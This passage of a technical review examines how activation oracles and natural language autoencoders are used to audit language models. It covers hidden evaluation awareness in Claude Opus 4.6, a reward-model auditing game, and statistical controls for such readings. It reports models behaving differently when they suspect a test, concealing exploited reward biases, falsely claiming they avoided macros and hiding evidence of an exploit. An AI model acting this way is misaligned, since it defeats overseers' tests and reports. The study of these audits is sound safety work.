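The affected oracles often gave a wrong word with high confidence, so asking the same question ten times and looking for agreement may not reveal the problem. Testing the oracle on another secret can also mislead. In a model trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model missed "leaf" but still gave "moon" a high probability, so an auditor who tested it only on "moon" would have concluded that it worked.

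## Readings of production models, where the right answer is unknown

Researchers who plant a secret in a model can check a probe's answers against it. With a released model, nobody knows for certain what the model believed while it was writing a reply. Researchers can only change something that should change the belief and see whether the reading changes with it, or look for separate evidence that supports the reading.

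The main attempt at such a reading is a May 2026 study in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They claim that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so, which researchers call unverbalized evaluation awareness. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will still pass.

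### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA's verbalizer and its reconstructor, the model that rebuilds the activation from the description, both start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained the verbalizer to write these guesses from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

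Joint training then rewarded descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation $h$ accurately. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the guesses and 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training.

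### One mention in fifty descriptions

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 doesn't blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentions a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations include the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

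To measure how often this happens, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions, and the whole transcript counted as showing awareness if the grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50.

They applied this rule to 16 evaluations and to ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and they treated that rate as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the rates: 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real programming problems),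 and less than 1 percent on conversations from claude.ai.

A rule that flags a transcript when just one of its 50 descriptions contains a mention magnifies small errors. If a fraction $q$ of descriptions contains a false mention that the grader accepts, and the errors are independent, the rule wrongly flags $1-(1-q)^{50}$ of transcripts. With an error rate of 0.1 percent per description, it wrongly flags about 5 percent of transcripts. The table also gives the rates for a stricter rule that requires two mentions.

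| Descriptions with a false mention | Transcripts flagged for one mention | Transcripts flagged for two | Reported rate similar to the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.005% | Upper limit for claude.ai |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% | The 5% line used for the 16 evaluations |
| 0.35% | 16% | 1.3% | Destructive coding |
| 0.6% | 26% | 3.6% | SWE-bench Verified |
| 1% | 39% | 8.9% | – |

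Checking the grader by hand can't rule out errors this rare. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions and agreed with the grader on 97 percent. Even if the grader had made no false accusations in that sample, its true rate of false accusations could have been as high as 1.6 percent, enough to flag 55 percent of transcripts.

The ordinary conversations are much better evidence. If the rule flags fewer than 1 percent of them and errors are independent, false mentions must occur in fewer than about one in 5,000 descriptions there. Errors at that rate can't explain the 26 percent on SWE-bench. The sample of Claude Code transcripts is weaker evidence. A result of 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation just over the 5 percent threshold may not differ from ordinary coding.

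False mentions could also be more common on evaluations than in ordinary use. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA was probably picking up their topic. Benchmarks also have recognizable formats. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but this phrase only identifies where a task came from. Someone who had read the transcript might say the same, and Opus 4.6 need not have concluded that it was being tested. For the safety tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included a closer comparison with real conversations flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The rate was low there too. A similar comparison for SWE-bench would use real bug reports from ordinary users, written in the benchmark's format.

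Counting the mentions in each transcript would help to distinguish persistent suspicion from scattered errors. If independent errors caused 26 percent of SWE-bench transcripts to be flagged, only about 4 percent of transcripts would contain two or more mentions. A model that suspected a test throughout its reply should produce many. The study itself recommends putting more trust in claims that recur across tokens, so it is odd to flag a transcript for a single mention. But requiring two mentions would miss more real cases. If awareness were detectable at 5 percent of tokens, requiring one mention would catch it 92 percent of the time, and requiring two would catch it 72 percent of the time.

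The NLA measure also misses awareness that a model states in writing. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicion more often than the measure flagged it. This is partly because the measure samples 50 random tokens, which may all fall outside a short passage in a long response. But the NLA's descriptions didn't indicate awareness even at tokens next to the written mention. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that a model suspected nothing.

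### Trying to move the belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next tried to make Opus 4.6 more or less likely to think it was being tested. They took its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested, subtracted its activations on a matched prompt, and added or subtracted the resulting vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they sampled, adding the vector raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share. This happened even on MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions on which the model never mentioned a test.

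The increase shows that the NLA can report such content when it is present, much as the activation oracle reported pirates. The decrease is better evidence about the unsteered model, because mentions that the NLA produces regardless of the activations should have remained after the subtraction. But subtracting a vector associated with tests may also remove traces of a benchmark's format, from which the NLA could have inferred a test, or simply disturb the activations. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would check whether disturbance alone causes the decrease.

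They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A chemistry question from GPQA, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The share of flagged transcripts was the same or lower on all 11, although several differences were within the noise. A reader of the rewritten prompts would probably also be less likely to call them tests, so the result could reflect either the model's suspicion or clues in the text.

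Work on classifier probes suggests that a probe for evaluation awareness may well be detecting prompt format instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format and style of prompts separately and found that linear probes for evaluation awareness responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalize across free-form prompts. An earlier study, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that its probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generalized to real test and deployment prompts, and took this as evidence that the model represents the difference between testing and deployment. But real test and deployment prompts also differ in format, so a probe that detected only format could have generalized in the same way. Rewriting a benchmark question as a chat message removes the format cue that such a probe would detect.

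The table lists the comparisons in the main text of the NLA study.

| Comparison | For evaluation awareness | For other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user traffic | Yes | – |
| Steering with a relevant vector | Yes | Planned rhymes and knowledge of a reward |
| Steering with a random vector | Not reported | Knowledge of a reward |
| Other tools that read activations | Not reported | A misreported tool result and the auditing game |
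| Follow-up question, with the transcript | Discussed, but no result reported | – |
| Random or swapped activations | Not reported | Not reported |

In the experiment with a random vector, a user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's description of the activation at the last token of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation at that token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did.

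This is evidence that information about the reward at that token affects the answer. It is less clear that the original description was accurate, because a vector that means "penalty" might have the same effect whatever the description said. Making the same edit to a description of a different text would be a closer control than a random vector. The behavior also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

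### Asking whether it was a test

An auditor could also ask the model, after it has replied, whether the conversation was a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of the evaluations as tests, compared with 12.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

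A falling rate of spontaneous mentions therefore doesn't show that awareness is falling. But these figures also suggest that much of what Opus 4.6 leaves out of its reasoning can be learned by asking it. If so, an auditor who only reads transcripts would miss the model's suspicion, but could find it by also interviewing the model.

Models tend to say yes when asked whether a prompt is a test, so their answers need to be compared with their answers about real conversations. In one comparison, five models from 2025 each received 976 opening prompts, half from evaluations and half from real use. After replying to each prompt, the models were asked whether it came from a test. All but GPT-5 Mini recognized most of the tests but also called most of the real prompts tests. An open-ended question about the user's motive, with no mention of tests, produced fewer false alarms but missed more of the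 tests. Searching the models' written reasoning for suspicion of a test classified almost every prompt as real use.

A model with this habit can still do better than chance, for instance if it labels 90 percent of tests and 70 percent of real prompts as tests. The 45.5 percent for Opus 4.6 should therefore be compared with the share of real conversations that the model would call tests when asked in the same way. The drawback that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out also remains, since a model may not work out that it was being tested until it is asked.

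### Awareness that shows in behavior

Instead of asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested, researchers can train it to behave differently when it does. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use more Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) in contexts that resemble evaluations. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being evaluated, then checked whether the code still differed.

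The written suspicion was not necessary for the difference in behavior. Without it, the gap in type hints between evaluation and deployment was still 7.0 percent in the main model, built on Nemotron, and 65.3 percent in a smaller model built on Qwen3.5. The gap shows awareness only to the extent that it exceeds the same model's gap before training, since a prompt that looks like a test may call for tidier code anyway.

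The cue can also be very simple. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* describes a Nemotron model of this kind that also learned to treat every interaction with a fictional company, Wood Labs, as an evaluation. A model could respond to the name without considering whether the rest of the conversation looks like a test.

Steering offers separate evidence that what a model says can fail to track how it behaves. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* steered a similarly trained model with a vector for recognizing an evaluation. This made the model behave more as it did in evaluations, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned being evaluated.

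None of this shows that a probe can tell when a model is aware that it is being evaluated. To test that directly, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed any discussion of evaluations or the symbol in the model's reasoning. The researchers can use the symbol to label each response as aware or unaware, then score a probe against those labels.

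They tested ten linear probes, activation oracles and 22 versions of the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words somewhat as the logit lens does. All were built on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. None reliably predicted the symbol from activations that preceded it. They did not test NLAs.

How damaging this is depends on what the symbol tracks. When the system prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, the model added the symbol to 99.7 percent of its answers to MMLU exam questions but only 5.0 percent of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. For 14 percent of HarmBench prompts but no MMLU questions, the original Qwen's written reasoning included a suspicion that the user intended to evaluate it, though it often recognized MMLU questions as test questions. The symbol may therefore mostly mean "this is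 an exam question", which is different from what a probe for suspicion of a safety test is meant to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the linear probes were trained specifically to detect recognition of test questions. Adding a statement that the interaction was an evaluation also raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3 percent, so the idea of evaluation does affect whether the model adds the symbol.

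Montoya and colleagues report better results for probes, with AUCs of 0.81 on the Nemotron model's responses and 0.71 on Qwen3.5's, even after removing mentions of evaluation. If those probes were scored on whether the prompt resembled an evaluation, their task was easier than predicting what the model would do in a particular response. A probe can identify the kind of prompt from its format even when the model doesn't use that information.

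### The reward-model auditing game

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden behavior was already known. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

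An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved strangely. To win, it had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the first-stage documents, because those agents quickly found the Oxford study by searching for "reward model".

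The NLA never trained on the Oxford documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it already had the study in its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the altered Haiku had learned. When the NLA describes an activation from a recipe and mentions "known reward model biases", the activation may have encoded that idea. It may also have encoded only the chocolate, and the verbalizer supplied the rest from its own weights, as Li and colleagues' verbalizers did with invented people.

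One result counts against pure recall. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases, such as particular recipe preferences, but not reward models. If reading about a bias were enough to trigger recall of the study, these NLAs should have mentioned it too. The comparison isn't decisive, because the NLAs came from separate training runs and mentions of the study varied a lot even within one run.

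Two further tests could settle the matter. An NLA started from the altered Haiku could read activations from ordinary Haiku on the same recipe. If the NLA still mentioned the Oxford study, the information must have come from the NLA's own weights. An NLA started from ordinary Haiku could also read the altered model's activations. This should be feasible, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also recovered the secret words of most Taboo models by having NLAs describe how the Taboo models' activations differed from those of the original models.

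If the verbalizer's memory of the study comes from the model under investigation, finding it shows something that model has stored, and an auditor may not care which explanation is right. But an auditor who wants to know what the model was representing when it added the chocolate still needs those tests.

The definition of a win also somewhat favors the NLA. The grader gave credit for internal readings in which the model labels its own behavior as reward-model bias, and an NLA can produce that label in words. The sparse autoencoder yielded features for individual biases but none for the wider concept. Agents without training data or a tool that writes sentences had few ways to meet the standard. Even with an NLA, agents failed in at least 85 percent of attempts.

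### What reconstruction accuracy measures

A high FVE doesn't show that an NLA's descriptions are true, even though the reconstructor receives nothing else as input. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without being true. For example, a reconstructor could learn to work with the verbalizer imagined earlier, which wrote "banana" for every activation about taxes.

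An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B comes close to this case. Researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and another starting from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After joint training, the usual NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68. But 99.3 percent of the second NLA's statements were implausible, meaning not true of the text. The usual NLA was a weak comparison, since about 92 percent of its statements were implausible too. Joint training had lowered its share of plausible statements from 21 to 7.6 percent as reconstruction improved.

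The most likely reason is that a few true words account for most of the FVE. Even the false guesses nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the usual guesses, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The falsehoods may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn. Both NLAs were small, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate statements, even though its FVE is lower.

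Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this NLA still makes false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or details. Given a text about Korean royal records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

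"This is a test" is a claim about theme, the kind the NLA most often gets right. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what a model is thinking could be false more often or less often.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether a reconstructor could tell a description from similar ones. It ranked the original description above ones written for other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in only one false claim, it ranked the original higher 60.2 percent of the time, which could easily be chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. But the test assumes that the autoencoder's original description is true. Where the original claim was also false, the reconstructor was choosing between two false claims, and a result near 50 percent would not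 be surprising.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tracked scores on several auditing tests over 500 rounds of training. All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds, but the NLAs then got worse at revealing how Qwen3-8B was solving mathematics problems and when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. An auditor choosing between two versions of an NLA therefore can't assume that the one with the higher FVE is more revealing.

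### Readings in safety audits

According to Donnelly and colleagues, developers' reports on new models, called system cards, usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the new model's written reasoning for mentions of a test. Some developers now also report activation readings, and the accompanying evidence varies.

The best-supported case comes from the audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with a different language, and found that the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never any other, so the NLA was not mentioning foreign languages at random. They then found training examples in which someone had translated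 the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. These examples are independent evidence because they would explain the behavior even if nobody had read an activation.

In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to the output, and the graphs suggested the same thing.

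Readings about graders are harder to check. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. The NLA can't simply have copied the grader from the text, but it could have guessed. A model trained this way may associate any task that looks like an exercise with a grader, and a verbalizer copied from that model would do the same. Measuring how often the NLA mentions graders in ordinary conversations would show how common such guesses are.

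Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead a grader. In another case, the model removed evidence of an exploit it had written, and the NLA described this as an attempt to avoid detection. A person might well reach the same conclusions from the transcripts alone, so the appropriate baseline is a language model given only the transcript.

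Steering, the other internal method in these audits, also needs checking for side effects. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four steering strategies from Claude's system cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Only one, based on the contrast between fiction and reality, transferred, and it changed both the model's awareness of being evaluated and how harmful its behavior was. If steering a model away from this awareness makes it behave worse, the vector may have affected its harmfulness directly.

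*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* measured what descriptions add to a transcript on a model whose answers could be checked. Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer from either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. It did better with the descriptions under nearly all of 32 wordings of the question. Qwen's activations therefore seem to hold information that it doesn't use when asked, although joint training may also have made the verbalizer better than Qwen at drawing such inferences. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either, so an auditor with a strong model to read the text would have gained little from the descriptions.

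Activation readings have done worse than the methods they were compared with at explaining why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected model behavior on mostly real user prompts and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

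They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Opus did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. This held for both models they studied, Gemma and Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools sometimes supplied useful information, but misleading output canceled out the gains. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behavior, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

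## Running all the comparisons on one finding

In this invented example, an experimenter runs all the comparisons on the same cases. Suppose a retailer trains a language model on its plans for 200 new shops and trains it not to reveal which city each shop will open in. In 200 conversations, one for each shop, the model helps staff with tasks such as hiring and deliveries without naming the city. The experimenter passes activations from each conversation to an activation oracle and asks it for the city. The oracle started as a copy of the model from before this training, so it can't already have the answers.

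The oracle names the right city in 124 of the 200 cases. The experimenter then runs three comparisons:

- A reader, the same earlier model without any activations, gets the text of each conversation and the oracle's question. It is right in 110 cases.
- The oracle gets shuffled activations, from a conversation about a shop in a different city, and the experimenter grades its answer against the original shop. It is right in 80 cases.
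- The experimenter asks the target model 100 direct questions about each shop. The model names the right city at least once for 150 shops.

### The oracle against the reader

The oracle leads the reader by 14 cases, or 7 percentage points. The experimenter counts how often each was right when the other was wrong to judge whether luck could explain the gap.

| | Reader right | Reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
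| Oracle right | 90 | 34 |
| Oracle wrong | 20 | 56 |

McNemar's test uses only the 54 cases in which exactly one of them was right. If the two were equally good, these cases would split like coin flips, about 27 each. The actual split gives:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(34-20)^2}{34+20} = \frac{196}{54} \approx 3.6$$

Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 6 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.06). This is weak evidence that the oracle is better, just short of the usual 5 percent threshold. The result is compatible with any lead from zero to about 14 points, so it isn't evidence of a tie.

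The chi-square figure is an approximation. The exact coin-flip calculation gives p = 0.076, and the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.058. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes mid-p tests as a balance between exact tests, which are too cautious, and approximate ones, which often produce too many false alarms.

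All versions assume that the cases are independent. If the 200 conversations had concerned only ten shops, the experimenter would have had far less evidence than 200 independent conversations provide. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) faced this problem in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* with 6,000 answers about only 20 secret words, because accuracy varied by an order of magnitude from one word to another. They checked their conclusions by resampling whole words instead of single answers.

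Running several tests also raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. Li and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If the experimenter compares the oracle with the reader and with shuffled activations, first on all 200 shops and then on a subset, the four tests lower the threshold from 5 percent to 1.25 percent.

### The oracle against shuffled activations

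The oracle is right in 62 percent of cases with the real activations and 40 percent with shuffled ones, a gain of 22 percentage points. An oracle could score 40 percent without the right activations by always answering "Leeds", if 80 of the shops are there. For each shop, the experimenter takes the shuffled activations from a conversation about a shop in another city, because the oracle could otherwise read the right answer from the wrong conversation.

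Chance is a poor explanation for this gain. McNemar's test uses the number of shops on which the oracle was right under only one condition. The totals don't give that number, but even the least favorable value consistent with them gives a chi-square of 9.9 and a p of about 0.002. The oracle's answers therefore depend on the activations, although the activations may have conveyed only hints that the reader also saw.

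### The cities that the model never names

The model named the right city at least once for 150 shops, so those cities don't count as hidden. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but excluding all 150 shops is cautious because it leaves only the 50 whose city never came up in 100 answers. Even for these, the model's true rate of naming the right city could be as high as 3 percent. A claim of hidden knowledge has to rest on these 50 shops, so the experimenter must repeat every comparison on them.

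The totals for all 200 shops don't determine the result. The table shows two possible outcomes, both consistent with every total given so far.

| On the 50 unstated cities | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and reader both right | 12 | 10 |
| Oracle alone right | 4 | 16 |
| Reader alone right | 5 | 3 |
| Neither right | 29 | 21 |
| Oracle right in total | 16 | 26 |
| Reader right in total | 17 | 13 |
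| Oracle right on shuffled activations | 16 | 12 |

In outcome A, the oracle does no better with real activations than with shuffled ones, and slightly worse than the reader. Its overall lead comes entirely from cities that the model would have named if asked, so the experiment does not support a claim of hidden knowledge.

In outcome B, the oracle is right twice as often as the reader. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p of about 0.003 for the split of 16 to 3. Suppose the oracle also gets 18 shops right only with the real activations and 4 right only with shuffled ones, which again gives a p of about 0.003. Both p-values are below the stricter threshold of 1.25 percent. On the other 150 shops, the oracle is right on 98 and the reader on 97, which is why the overall test looked unconvincing.

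Outcome B supports a claim about the 50 shops as a group. An auditor can't use it to tell which of the oracle's 26 correct answers came from reading the activations, because the oracle answers correctly about a quarter of the time even when given the wrong activations.

### The claim that each pattern permits

In the table below, "above" means the oracle leads by more than chance would usually produce, and "level" means the experimenter found no such lead. A small sample can make an oracle look level when it isn't.

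| Oracle against shuffled activations | Oracle against reader | Does the model state the fact when asked? | Strongest claim permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Level | Yes or no | The oracle gives this answer, but nothing shows that it read it |
| Level | Above | Yes or no | The oracle guesses better than the reader |
| Above | Level | Yes or no | The activations contain the text, or enough of it to answer |
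| Above | Above | Yes | The model represents the fact and will state it |
| Above | Above | No | The model represents something it does not state in answer to these questions |

The last two claims also require that the oracle hasn't learned the fact itself and isn't simply better than the reader at using hints. To test both, researchers can run the same conversations through the model from before it learned the plans and give the oracle the resulting activations.

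*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a similar check. Three models with different secret words processed the same user message, and a verbalizer named each model's own word at 12 to 25 percent of the positions in the shared text. Because the text was the same for all three models, recovering it can't explain the different answers. How often the verbalizer named the other models' words would show how many of these mentions were guesses.

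### When the comparisons disagree

An oracle can do much better on the relevant activations than on unrelated ones and still reveal nothing beyond what the text shows. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested whether an oracle could tell what Qwen3-8B was about to recommend. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies.

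Jo took activations from just before the recommendation and asked the oracle whether Qwen would say "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that recommended walking. It answered "walk" for only 17 percent of activations from unrelated prompts, so a default toward "walk" doesn't explain the result. But it also answered "walk" for 5 of the 6 replies that recommended driving. Jo suggests that Qwen initially favored walking in those replies too and switched to driving late.

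A simpler explanation is that the oracle, which is a copy of Qwen, could have recovered the user's question from the activations and answered it as Qwen usually does. Jo tested whether the oracle was repeating words from the probed text. Eight of the probed stretches contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle still answered "walk" for five of them. But it could still have recovered the question, which came much earlier in the conversation. Giving an ordinary Qwen the text up to the same point and asking it the question the oracle was asked would test this directly. Jo calls the findings preliminary because the samples are small.

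Even a perfect score against unrelated activations doesn't show that a description's claims are true. The reconstructor in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* could always match a description to its conversation, but it did little better than chance at rejecting false versions of the description, even those with four false claims. Changing one token in a description rotated the rebuilt activation by only 1.6 degrees, while the reconstructor's ordinary error was 22 degrees.

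### Fixing the questions and the grading in advance

Small changes in a question's wording can decide whether an oracle appears to work. Jo gave an oracle activations that included the beginning of Qwen's recommendation, so the recommendation should have been easy to read. The open question "What answer is this model going to give?" produced the right answer in 2 of 16 cases. "What is the model recommending?" produced it in 7, and "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" in 11. Trying several questions on the test cases and reporting the best result will overstate the oracle's accuracy. The fair procedure is to choose the question using separate conversations, then use it unchanged for the oracle, the reader and the shuffled activations.

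The question that worked best for Jo also named the only two possible answers. An experimenter should therefore ask an open question first, in a separate run, and offer options only afterward. Zhao and colleagues avoid leading the verbalizer by giving it no question. If the oracle can answer only when given the options, the reader needs the same options. The order of the options can also matter, so Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle about "evaluation or deployment" in both orders and averaged the results.

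Information can be present even when an open question fails to elicit it. On Qwen3-8B, Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle identified the secret word in 41 percent of cases when it wrote freely, and in 65 percent when they scored each of the 20 possible words instead. Nearly all of its wrong free answers were words outside the list, including generic ones such as "secret" and "password". When it named no word on the list, scoring the list found the right one in 40 percent of cases.

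Every method should also get the same number of attempts. If a reading counts as correct when any one of four samples is correct, as in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the baselines need four samples too.

Length limits can have a similar effect. In Jo's first run, Qwen seemed to make fewer mistakes when it reasoned before answering. But 35 of the replies with reasoning contained no recommendation, and in 31 of those a 1,024-token limit had cut off the reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

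The grader shouldn't know which method produced each answer. In the shop example, the grader would receive all the answers in random order, with the correct city but without the conversation. An oracle may have a recognizable style, so it helps to reduce each answer to the city it names before grading.

Vague answers should count as wrong. Suppose 20 of the oracle's 76 wrong answers were "a city in the north" when the shops were in Leeds. A lenient grader would raise the oracle's score from 124 to 144 but give no extra credit to a reader that named Sheffield. The oracle's lead would grow from 14 cases to 34, though it had not identified any more cities. This is a realistic concern, since *Current activation oracles are hard to use* classified about half of an oracle's answers as vague or generic.

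The grader also needs to be checked against human labels. Jo's first grader, a set of text-matching rules, disagreed with the human labels on 20 of 32 new cases. Jo replaced it with a language model after the model agreed with human labels on 62 of 64 cases (97 percent), above the 95 percent threshold set beforehand.

### Confidence is not evidence of reading

An oracle that gives the same answer every time, or assigns it a high probability, may seem more likely to have read it from the activations. Torrielli and colleagues studied whether an oracle's confidence matches its accuracy. If it does, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. They sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and measured the average gap, called the expected calibration error:

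$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The table shows results for the oracle that reads Qwen3-8B. Here AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40.2% | 5.7% | 0.83 |
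| Probability of the answer word | 41.4% | 25.5% | 0.84 |
| Number the oracle writes when asked | 41.4% | 58.2% | 0.52 |
| Relative score among the 20 possible words | 64.6% | 7.8% | 0.94 |

Agreement and the probability of the answer word separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Agreement is better calibrated because an oracle can express the same answer in many ways, which lowers the probability of any one wording. The confidence level that the oracle writes is nearly useless. In one example, an oracle for another model wrote 100 percent for both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement gave 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one.

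The 5.7 percent error is also the best result for agreement at a sampling temperature of 1. On the three other oracles, the error was between 13 and 18 percent. At a temperature of 0.3, it rose to 33 percent on Qwen3-8B because the samples agreed too often. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret may not have any such words.

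Good calibration doesn't show that an oracle reads activations. In the shop example, an oracle that ignored its input and always answered "Leeds" with 40 percent confidence would have zero calibration error, because 80 of the 200 shops are in Leeds. Similarly, Torrielli and colleagues fitted a correction to their oracle's written confidence numbers on half of the answers, which lowered the calibration error on the other half from 58 percent to about 1 percent. The corrected numbers were accurate on average but still couldn't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

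Torrielli and colleagues have separate evidence that their oracles read activations, since all four did much better on 20 secret words than the 5 percent an oracle could reach without activations. With such evidence, an experimenter can use an oracle's confidence to help decide which answers to check first. Shuffling is a further test. When the oracle receives activations from a shop in another city, its confidence in the original shop's city should fall. Its overall confidence may stay high, since it may now be reading the other city correctly.

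### Changing what the activations represent

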